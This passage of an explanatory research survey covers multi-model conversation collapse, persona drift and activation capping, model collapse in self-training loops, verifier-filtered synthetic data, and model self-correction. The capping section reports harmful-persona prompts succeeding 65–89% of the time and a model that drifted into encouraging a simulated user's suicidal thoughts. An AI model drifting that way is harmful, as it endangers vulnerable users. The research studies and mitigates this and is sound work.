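Here $\mu$ is the centre of a model's endpoints and $W$ is their average squared distance from it. Two models with the same endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models that Ko and Geiping scored fell below 2. The repeated runs and the models' styles are better evidence.

To measure style, another model rated every reply from 0 to 1 on several traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 on this trait to Qwen 3.5's 0.12. Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement and 0.03 for rebuttal, although its two copies were supposed to be on opposite sides. Grok 4.1 scored 0.12 for agreement.

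When two different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself (self-play). GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended up 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved along the line from its self-play endpoint to its partner's, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 meaning it reached the partner's endpoint. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67.

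Some of this movement would appear even if the partners had no influence. Each self-play endpoint depends partly on chance, so a new run would tend to land closer to the average, which often means closer to the partner. The change in style is more convincing evidence of influence, because models paired with Claude Haiku commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play. Pairing different models may therefore add less variety than hoped if one takes on the other's habits.

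### A thousand rounds with nothing to do

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations with no topic. They put three copies of a model together and told each one that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever it wanted. The copies had access to recent messages and a memory of older ones, but no other input. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each completed three runs of 1,000 rounds.

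Kong and colleagues divided each run into blocks of ten rounds and converted each block into an embedding $e_t$. They then measured how far the conversation had moved from its first block:

$$D_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_1).$$

This measure is 0 when two blocks have the same embedding and grows as their meanings diverge. It rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. But in the last 200 rounds, the models were still introducing 0.70 new words per 100, twice as many as random draws from the same word frequencies would produce. Kong and colleagues call this combination of new words and limited new meaning *semantic collapse*.

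A conversation can stay close to its starting point without becoming narrower, so the researchers also measured the range of meanings at each stage. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct meanings a sample contains, as a fraction of the sample's size. It fell only about 3%, from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. In a separate analysis based on word counts, the effective number of topics in a block fell by a third, from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

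A classifier trained on shorter runs could still tell which of the five models had written the text, so the conversations did not all converge on one end state. The average probability it gave to the correct model was 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.72 for the least recognisable model. This fits Ko and Geiping's finding that each model has its own region.

For a human comparison, Kong and colleagues took six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and had four models discuss the same questions. They compared 20,000 tokens from each discussion:

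| | People on Reddit | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the start | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Vendi score | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Change in Vendi score, early to late | +0.025 | −0.015 |

The models were much less varied than the people, but most of that gap was there from the start. The decline during the conversation was small by comparison, so "collapse" is a rather strong word.

New people also kept joining the Reddit discussions, and many were presumably answering the original question from their own experience. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the gap in distance only from 0.140 to 0.126. But no such adjustment can show how three people would do if they talked only to each other for 1,000 rounds with no news from outside. The study therefore compares closed conversations with open ones as much as it compares models with humans.

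### Why noise didn't bring variety back

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in three runs of 200 rounds for each model. They allowed longer messages, removed the memory, gave the agents different personas, mixed models from different developers and changed the number of agents. None of these reliably increased variety. A single model talking to itself also levelled off, so the agents' influence on each other can't be the whole cause.

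Raising the temperature increased vocabulary enormously. Between temperatures of 0 and 2, the number of distinct words grew about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini. Variety of meaning fell, both within a run (distance from its own start) and between separate runs:

| Model | Temperature | Within a run | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
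| GPT-4-mini | 0 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4-mini | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

At a temperature of 2, the models wrote a jumble of code, names and fragments from several languages. Every fragment counts as a new word, but blocks of such text are much alike, which is probably why their embeddings hardly differed. Conversations generally moved furthest from their start at intermediate temperatures. Kong and colleagues suggest that a model needs some randomness to find a new idea, but enough coherence to develop it over several turns. Their default temperature of 0.9 was already in the middle of the range.

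In another test, they added an unrelated passage to the agents' prompts every 30 rounds. The conversation changed briefly and then returned to its usual region. Adding noise to the straight-line formula that Perez and colleagues used for attractors shows why this might happen. Let $x_t$ be the conversation's distance from the place where it normally settles, and suppose that each step keeps only a fraction $s$ of that distance and adds some noise $\eta_t$:

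$$x_{t+1} = s\,x_t + \eta_t, \qquad 0 < s < 1.$$

A push of size $\delta$ shrinks to $s^k\delta$ after $k$ steps. With $s = 0.5$, an eighth of it is left after three steps. If the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the conversation's long-run variance is $\sigma^2/(1-s^2)$, so more noise makes the conversation wander further around the same centre. The centre moves only if something preserves the useful departures from it or new information keeps arriving.

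The experiment's software never saved the new passages to the agents' memory, which made them especially easy to forget. The experiment also covered only three runs of one model, GPT-4-mini. Brief interruptions wore off under those conditions, but a source document that stays in the context could have a much more lasting effect.

Two of the 13 interventions were forms of selection, and they failed as noise did. In the first, the software chose among the 5 to 15 most probable next tokens, penalising those that would make a message resemble recent ones. Choosing less familiar tokens doesn't necessarily lead to less familiar ideas. With Llama-3-8B, the average distance from the start fell from 0.144 to 0.110, and the distance between runs fell from 0.214 to 0.108.

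The second used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen-7B for messages that differed from its earlier ones and from the other agents' messages. The model learned to write nonsense. Distance from the start increased sharply, but most of the gain came from an early jump, and it was no longer statistically significant when Kong and colleagues measured from rounds 11 to 20 instead. Separate runs became more different from each other because each repeated its own kind of nonsense.

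Both interventions selected for difference, with no check on whether the result was worth saying. Nonsense lowered the measured variety between runs in the temperature test but raised it in the reinforcement-learning test, so someone has to read the text to tell whether a high score is an improvement.

### How far the evidence for collapse goes

For ordinary text, embedding distance seems to track meaning. Kong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances, and their ratings had correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 with distance. But the judges were also language models, and they rated text from the standard runs, so this doesn't validate the scores for nonsense.

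The null results are less certain than the number of interventions suggests. With only three runs per condition for each model, the experiments could easily miss a moderate improvement. Kong and colleagues also tested just one or a few versions of each idea, and they say other versions might work.

The lack of a task matters more. When the prompt asks for nothing, a conversation can stay in one place without failing at any goal. An agent fixing a bug should stay on the subject, and its test results keep giving it information that it didn't write. These experiments show what a model does without a task or outside input, which is useful for understanding an idle agent or a group of agents asked to brainstorm. They provide little evidence about whether the same agent would lose track of a well-defined job.

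The cause is also unsettled. To test whether the models were too agreeable, Kong and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama-3-8B. This reduced its tendency to side with the user by 58%, but its conversations were no more varied. Two models that outside developers had modified to refuse less showed the same pattern, so safety training isn't obviously the cause either.

They favor copying as the explanation. They replayed conversations through Llama-3-8B and looked at *induction heads*, components that use much the same shortcut Xu and colleagues proposed for repeated sentences. In 759 cases of copying, the copied token was the model's top prediction 61% of the time, and the copying strengthened slightly as the conversation went on. These results make copying a plausible cause, but they don't show that a model would explore more without it.

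### Drifting away from the assigned role

A model can also drift from its instructions. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they had to argue, and some GPT models told to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout. Ko and Geiping also cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself.

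In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They recorded activations while three open models answered questions either normally or in roles such as a ghost, a pirate or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for normal answers. The difference is a direction in activation space called the *assistant axis*. A reply's position along this axis indicates how much the model is behaving as its usual assistant.

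The direction also affects behaviour. Pushing activations slightly away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on another identity. One Qwen model, asked to play an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing activations further made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues simulated ordinary conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the human users. The assistants stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that revealed emotional distress or asked the assistant to reflect on its own nature were especially likely to cause drift.

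The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, and much less on its previous position. This suggests that a change of subject could bring the persona back.

When two copies of a model talk with no task, there is no user to change the subject. If they start asking each other about their own nature, each sends the kind of message that makes the other drift. This could help explain spiritual bliss, especially since models write mystical prose at the far end of the axis. But Lu and colleagues studied assistants talking with simulated users, so the connection is only a guess.

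### Holding the persona in place

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to limit drift, called *activation capping*. It leaves an activation alone unless its position on the assistant axis falls below a threshold $\tau$, in which case it moves the activation back to the threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is a vector of length 1 along the axis, and $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the activation's position on it. If the threshold is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3 units in the assistant direction, but if the position is 12, nothing changes. Capping is therefore a constraint that acts inside the model.

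In tests on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that tell a model to adopt a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. In one long conversation, Llama had drifted into encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

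Capping still leaves a large risk. Without it, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models in the study, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues found the best settings by searching many combinations of layers and thresholds, some of which reduced performance. They chose among them using the same kinds of tests they report, so the trade-off may be somewhat worse on new tasks.

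The threshold was close to the average position of normal assistant replies, so capping probably alters many harmless replies too. None of the four benchmarks measures creative writing, although requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end. A novelist might therefore notice a decline in quality that the benchmarks missed. Capping also requires access to a model's activations, which developers using a commercial model through an API normally don't have. It controls only the persona, so a model could still lose the engineer's inspection date while sounding like a helpful assistant.

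## Which kinds of selection keep a generation loop stable?

Rewarding novelty didn't enrich the conversations Kong and colleagues studied, but activation capping, which uses a fixed threshold, did limit drift. Most of the theory of why some kinds of selection work and others fail comes from studies of the training loop, in which models learn from published text from earlier models.

### How rare words disappear by chance

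Riis represents the training loop with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting what followed the same few words in a corpus. In each generation, a model is fitted to the corpus, and the text it generates replaces some or all of that corpus.

Nothing in this loop favours one word over another, yet rare words still vanish. If a word makes up a fraction $p$ of the corpus and the software draws $M$ words independently, the probability that the new batch doesn't contain it is $(1-p)^M$. Suppose a word makes up 0.00001 of the corpus, or one word in 100,000, and the batch has 120,000 words. The batch will contain the word 1.2 times on average, but

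$$(1-0.00001)^{120{,}000} \approx e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30,$$

so there is a 30% chance that it won't contain the word at all. If the batch replaces the whole corpus, the loss is permanent, because these models give zero probability to words they have never encountered.

Geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model. A word's expected frequency never changes, since batches with two or three copies make up for those with none. But a word can't return once its count reaches zero, so the vocabulary shrinks over time.

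Riis ran the loop for 12 generations on the works of three authors, using models that look at the previous two words:

| Author | Words kept, half the text replaced each time | Words kept, all replaced | Three-word sequences kept, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 83.6% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Jane Austen | 81.9% | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Charles Darwin | 80.8% | 40.8% | 16.5% |

Phrases disappear faster than words because a phrase survives only if the model reproduces all its words in the same order. When a model has no record of what follows a two-word phrase, it falls back on what usually follows the second word alone, so distinctive prose becomes generic.

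Chance also removes rare mistakes. When Riis added unusual spellings to Austen's text, they became rarer and the standard spellings took over, but rare correct words disappeared too. A loop without quality control can therefore seem to be correcting its text.

### Typical text and text that meets a standard

Selection changes the odds. Let $p(a)$ be the model's probability for the next token $a$, and let $w(a)$ be the chance that a text continuing with $a$ will be accepted. Among accepted texts, the token's probability is

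$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)\,w(a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,w(b)}.$$

Suppose a model picks one token 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. If 10% of texts that continue with the first token pass a test, and 90% of texts that continue with the second pass, then 69% of the texts that readers and later models see will continue with the second token.

Riis distinguishes two kinds of rule for what gets published. Under a *descriptive* rule, agents publish text that reflects the current corpus, without applying any standard of quality. Under a *normative* rule, they favour text that meets a standard, such as a program that passes its tests or a proof in which every step is valid. Riis proves that, even if the agents plan several words ahead, the descriptive loop can be stable only if the corpus contains nothing beyond what a short-memory model could reproduce. With a suitable normative rule, the corpus can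 become stable and still keep longer patterns.

A model with a short memory can lose longer patterns in its training text. Suppose the text is 001001001 and so on, and the model predicts each symbol only from the one before it. It learns that 0 always follows 1, and that 0 and 1 are equally likely after a 0. Its output has the same proportions of single symbols and pairs as the original, but it also contains 000 and 101, which never appear in the original.

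Riis measures retained structure by comparing the corpus with the output of a short-memory model fitted to it. The gap is the number of extra bits per block that you would need to store the corpus using a code designed for that model's output. In this example, the blocks 001, 010 and 100 each make up a third of the original. The short-memory model gives 010 the right probability but gives the other two only a sixth each, so the gap is

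$$\tfrac13\log_2 1 + \tfrac13\log_2 2 + \tfrac13\log_2 2 = \tfrac23 \text{ of a bit}.$$

A gap of zero means that a longer memory would gain nothing from the text.

Riis then compared the two rules using a vocabulary of five symbols, models that predict from the last two symbols, and blocks of five symbols. After 40 generations, the gap was below 0.00001 bits under the descriptive rule and 2.57 bits under the normative one, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.64 bits.

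The paper is inconsistent about the second figure. In the main text, the caption gives 2.57 bits, but the plot above it is labelled 0.109. The plot's entropy axes are in nats, but 2.57 bits is 1.78 nats, so units don't explain the difference. The appendix, which describes the experiment in full, gives 2.57 in the text and 2.571 on its own plot, so 2.57 is probably right and the main plot probably comes from another run. The contrast between the rules holds either way, because both values are above zero, but if 0.109 is in nats, that run kept only about a sixteenth as much structure.

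The normative run is also a weaker test of filtering than it sounds, because 80% of the new text in every generation came straight from a fixed distribution that already contained the long patterns. No filter had to separate good text from bad, so the run shows that a loop can keep structure if something keeps supplying it.

Riis tried a filter on the Conan Doyle corpus that favoured words from which the model could continue for several steps without falling back on a shorter context. The model used its full context for longer, but the text became more repetitive. The filter had selected for text that was easy to continue, which is a poor standard for readers.

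Riis links n-gram models to transformers, the networks behind current language models, through a theorem about training, but doesn't claim that the two behave alike. With enough data and a flexible enough model of any architecture, learning to predict the next token reproduces the distribution of the published text. A later model can thus inherit the effects of a filter without running it, but it also inherits the gaps in the published text. If people publish only finished proofs, a model learns what proofs look like but has few failed attempts from which to learn how people search for them.

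### How accurate does copying have to be?

A good standard still can't preserve a text that gets damaged faster than selection can remove the damage. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit for self-copying molecules in 1971. Suppose that a sequence of $L$ letters produces $\sigma$ copies for every one that an average competitor produces, and that each letter is copied correctly with probability $q$. A whole copy is then correct with probability $q^L$. The sequence persists only if

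$$\sigma q^L > 1, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{-\ln q}.$$

If $\sigma q^L$ is below 1, correct copies multiply more slowly than the competitors do, and their share shrinks towards zero.

If a sequence of 1,000 letters is copied with 99.9% accuracy per letter, 37% of copies are correct. With a twofold selective advantage, $\sigma q^L$ is 0.74, so the sequence is lost even though selection always favours it. Halving the error rate raises $\sigma q^L$ to 1.21, so the sequence survives, but correct copies still make up only 21% of the population because new errors keep arising.

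This is the horizon formula from the compounding argument, with the success rate set to $1/\sigma$. A twofold advantage can preserve a sequence up to the length at which half of all copies are flawless. The maximum length is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, so raising $\sigma$ from 2 to 200 makes it less than eight times longer, while cutting the error rate to a tenth makes it ten times longer.

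Eigen's model is only an analogy for language models. It assumes a huge population, independent errors, and that every letter matters, whereas a paraphrase can change most of its words without losing meaning. If each candidate has an independent 37% chance of being flawless, a harness that draws five gets at least one flawless candidate 90% of the time. Shared omissions, as in the bridge example, would lower that figure. Still, the inequality shows why better selection is a poor substitute for more accurate copying.

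### Is collapse automatic?

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output makes them lose the rare parts of the original distribution. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the simplest case. If you repeatedly fit a normal distribution to $n$ data points and replace them with $n$ new points drawn from it, the variance eventually goes to zero. With 100 points, the variance typically falls by about 1% per generation, so it halves in about 70 generations.

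That result depends on throwing away the old data each time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that keeping the real data and adding each new batch to it can prevent collapse. For the normal distribution, Qiao and colleagues give the average long-run variance, as a share of the original, as

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 98% for $n = 100$. The new points still contain random errors, but the growing pool averages them out.

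Fresh real data can also stabilise a loop. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses groups of models that train on an unfiltered mix of real data and each other's output. It proves that small disturbances die out if the share of synthetic data is low enough. How low it must be depends on how strongly the models react to each other.

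The loop is stable here, but the models become more alike. Suppose two models each have to learn only an average, and the real averages are 10 and 20. If each trains on equal parts of its own real data and the other's output, they settle at 13.3 and 16.7, which removes two-thirds of the difference between them. Ko and Geiping saw the same trade-off when different chat models debated each other and ended up closer together, although no weights changed in those debates.

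A training loop can avoid collapse without selection, as long as enough real data stays in it. Selection matters most when real data is scarce or when the aim is to improve on the existing data.

### What happens when people keep what they like

The most common filter on published text is preference, since people post the outputs they like and ignore the rest. Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that when a model repeatedly trains on outputs chosen this way, it loses variety and ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward.

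A short calculation shows how little preference this takes. If people accept an output $x$ with probability $a(x)$ and each new model reproduces the accepted outputs exactly, then after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,a(x)^t.$$

Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and people accept one 60% of the time and the other 50% of the time. After 20 rounds of this selection, the first style outnumbers the second by $1.2^{20}$ to 1, or about 38 to 1, even though people accepted the second style half the time.

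In biological terms this is directional selection. A pass-or-fail standard is gentler, because it leaves two styles in the same proportions if both pass equally often. But even a small difference in pass rates compounds, so a style that passes slightly more often will eventually become much more common.

### Where verified loops end up

A verifier can do more than prevent collapse if it has information that the model lacks. In 2024, Feng and colleagues studied classifiers trained on partly wrong synthetic labels and found a sharp transition between complete failure and perfect accuracy, depending on how often the verifier accepted correct and incorrect labels.

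An example shows why such a threshold can exist. Suppose 60% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, and a verifier accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 57% of the labels it accepts are right. If the errors are random and there is plenty of data, a slim majority is enough because the errors cancel out.

A model's own errors are rarely that random. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore allow the model and the verifier to each be wrong in a consistent direction. In their theory, a model estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, generates data from its estimate, and retrains on the data points that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts points close enough to its own version of the equation, which may be slightly off. They prove that the model converges to the verifier's version, whether or not it is correct.

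To see how this plays out, suppose the true value of some quantity is 10. A model starts with an estimate of 8 and generates values around it with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts values near 11, and the average of the accepted values becomes the model's next estimate. With unlimited samples, the estimates are:

| Round | Accepts 9 to 13 | Accepts 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 | 8.0 |
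| 1 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 11.0 |

With the looser verifier, the model is almost exactly right after two rounds, but every further round moves it closer to a wrong value. A developer who stopped checking against reality at round two would think the loop was working. The stricter verifier gets the model to the same wrong value faster. It also rejects about 98% of the first batch, compared with 84% for the looser one, which matters when samples are hard to produce.

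Yi and colleagues found similar early gains in practice. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they became sharp and looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to summarise news and report results consistent with the theory, though the model had only 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

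Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026), the verifier measures exactly how far each generated answer is from the truth and accepts those within a threshold. Tightening the threshold makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When fine-tuning changed only some of the model's coefficients, the error first fell as the threshold tightened and then rose.

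They also found that adding random noise to the generated answers can reduce the final error. With too little noise, the verifier mostly accepts answers that the model already gets right, so retraining on them teaches it little. With more noise, some answers land on the far side of the truth, and the accepted ones pull the model towards it. If the threshold $\delta$ is well below the noise level $\tilde\sigma$ and the whole model is retrained, the squared error inherited from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$. Halving the threshold would cut that part of the error to a sixteenth, but the verifier would accept only about half as many samples. Repeating the process shrinks the inherited error by a similar factor each time. The noise gives the verifier variation to select from, as in natural selection, which explains why noise can help when a verifier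 is present even though it did nothing for Kong and colleagues' conversations.

Which correct examples to keep depends on how good the model already is. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) prove that, for a simple classifier with an excellent filter, a strong generator gains most from hard examples and a weak one from easy examples. The result for weak generators is the one relevant to collapse, because a model training on its own flawed output is a weak generator.

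They see the same pattern in published results on AIME, the maths contest. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.7% overall after fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full 59,000 they were selected from. But on the hardest questions, a set of 1,000 examples gave 28.4% and a set of a million gave 64.9%. These two sets came from different sources, so quantity may not be the only reason for the gap.

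### When the verifier's reference is too narrow

A verifier can make a loop collapse even when all its judgments are accurate. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital that generates synthetic patient records and keeps those that most resemble its real patients. If the hospital mostly treats older people, the verifier will discard realistic records of children, and the next model will generate fewer of them.

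Keeping all the old data, the usual remedy, fails when each generation adds only the share of new samples closest to a fixed target. One proof shows that, in a model of this loop, the variance of the whole pool goes to zero, whereas without selection it would stay near its original level.

The mechanism is easiest to follow once the pool's average has reached the target. Let the selected samples have a fraction $b$ of the pool's current variance, and let every batch be as large as the original dataset. Then

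$$V_t = \frac{t\,V_{t-1} + b\,V_{t-1}}{t+1} = V_{t-1}\left(1 - \frac{1-b}{t+1}\right),$$

which falls like $t^{-(1-b)}$. If the filter keeps the closest half of the samples, $b$ is about 0.14. The variance drops to 14% of its original value after ten generations and to 2% after a hundred. This is a power law, so it is slower than exponential decay, but most of the damage comes early.

The original records are still in the pool and retrievable, but they now make up so little of it that a model fitted to the whole pool barely reflects them. Giving real data a fixed share of every training set would avoid this dilution.

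Qiao and colleagues propose filtering against a broader reference, a kind of average of several institutions' data distributions that the institutions compute jointly without sharing any records. In their experiments, this reduced the loss of diversity, while filtering against one institution's skewed data failed. The reference still reflects only the institutions that take part.

### When the verifier changes along with the model

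In all these theories the verifier stays the same from round to round. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, describe one that changed. They trained a model to judge whether answers met the user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation, then repeatedly retrained it on its own past judgements. Although the answers stayed the same, the model accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable on their own. Li and colleagues report this from ongoing work and give no figures.

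They explain it with a bound on how much a model can know about a task. Let $X$ be the task, $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds, and $S$ any signal from outside, such as a test result or a fixed set of criteria. Then

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The last term is what the signal reveals about the task beyond what the model already contains. Without an outside signal that term is zero, so the model's information about the task can only stay the same or fall. A judge that learns only from itself is in this position.

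The bound limits how much information a loop can gain, but it doesn't guarantee any gain. It also counts information a model contains but can't easily use. A model might get better at applying what it already knows without gaining any information in this sense, so a closed loop doesn't necessarily make it perform worse.

### What carries over when the weights stay fixed

Most long chains run on a model whose weights never change, and only some of these results apply to them. Vocabulary loss isn't permanent in these chains, because a model with fixed weights can still produce a word a thousand rounds after it drops out of a document. Facts that came only from the document, such as the March inspection, can still disappear permanently.

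The need for outside information carries over from training to chains of generation. Li and colleagues' bound still holds if $Z_t$ stands for the text a chain passes on rather than for the model's weights. It is then closely related to the inequality that Geng and colleagues applied to repeated rewriting. Keeping the source document in the context plays the same role in a chain as keeping the real data does in training, and accumulating drafts could dilute the source much as generated data can dilute the real data.

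Convergence to the verifier's position only partly applies when the model's weights are fixed. Retraining changes the model, so its old habits fade, but with fixed weights those habits influence every new draft. Suppose that in the earlier example, each round's proposals centre halfway between the current value and the model's habitual 8. If each round's average accepted value becomes the next input, the process settles at about 9.8 with the looser verifier and 10.6 with the stricter one, instead of 11 with both. Strictness now affects where the chain ends up as well as how fast it gets there. A loose verifier leaves the chain just inside the limit of what it accepts, on the side nearer the model's habitual value.

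This is a toy calculation, but it matches what one would expect from Perez and colleagues' attractors, which pull a text towards the model's usual tone and length at every step. It also suggests that a filter on a fixed model has to stay on permanently, whereas a retrained model keeps some of the filter's effect.

A judge with fixed weights can't retrain itself into rejecting everything. Its earlier verdicts can still influence it if they remain in its context, much as wrong sums influenced the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues point to an Anthropic harness that avoids part of this problem by having one agent write and a separate, unchanging agent judge. They say this worked much better than having one agent do both.

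## Can a model check its own output, or must the check come from outside?

Having one agent write and another judge can help because the judge doesn't have the writer's earlier text in its context, and because it may have information the writer lacks. Separating three kinds of check helps show which reason matters more. A model can reread its own answer, a second model can judge it, or something other than a language model, such as a compiler or a measurement, can test it.

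### Rereading with no new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise their answer and answer again. GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2's score fell from 62% to 36.5%. Earlier studies had reported gains, but their software used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%.

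Miranda's two-state model applies here too, with rounds of revision as its steps. If a share $a$ of first answers is right, and revision spoils a right answer with probability $c$ and fixes a wrong one with probability $r$, accuracy improves only if $r/c$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. For a model that starts at 95.5% accuracy, revision must be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With an answer key, $c$ is zero, so revision can't lower accuracy.

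Part of the difficulty is that models treat their own text differently from a user's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The "blind spot" was

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{mistake in its own answer})}{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{mistake in the user's message})}.$$

Language models often fail to correct mistakes in their own answers that they would correct if a user had made them. Tsui measures this blind spot as the relative drop in how often a model recovers from a mistake when the mistake is its own. The drop averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, so a model that recovers from 60% of the user's mistakes would recover from only about 21% of the same mistakes in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%,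 so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem to training conversations, which almost never show an assistant correcting itself.

These mistakes were artificial, though, and some were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. When Tsui took real model errors and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Making a model treat its answer as someone else's would therefore leave most of its real errors in place.

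### What reinforcement learning changed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to make better second attempts at competition maths problems:

| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed (share of all problems) | Spoiled (share of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
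| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, rereading lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points; afterward, it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, although it also had fewer wrong answers left to fix.

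Simply training on examples of corrections had worked badly. Some models learned to repeat their first answer almost unchanged. Others learned to correct the mistakes in the training examples but not the ones they made themselves. Kumar and colleagues instead rewarded good second attempts, at first while keeping the first attempts close to the original model's. They then trained both attempts together and added a bonus to the reward for the second:

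$$\text{reward} = R_2 + \alpha\,(R_2 - R_1),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling one costs 2. They trained for only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

This method still relies on an outside check, because the rewards come from an answer key, though the model keeps some of the benefit after training. Later work also depends on outside checks. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) describes training a model on its own critiques, but selecting the useful ones requires known answers, and models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little.

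Reasoning models reread their work without being prompted, but they seldom change their answers. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of these models did on maths problems after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of the later passages either kept the same answer or changed it without affecting whether it was right. Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers, although the extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of the tokens. These figures understate how much reasoning models correct themselves, because they exclude corrections made before the first answer.

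Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on reasoning cut off at points ranging from the first answer to the sixth. Training on the longest versions gave final accuracy about 4 points higher than training on the shortest. Nearly all the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections. Examples of reflection can therefore be useful in training even if the trained model's own reflection rarely corrects a wrong answer.

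Rereading its own answer helps a model much more when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) with SAT problems, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long logical formula. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. A second attempt removed about 66% of errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 10.6% of its answers but spoiled 9.3%, so it gained very little.

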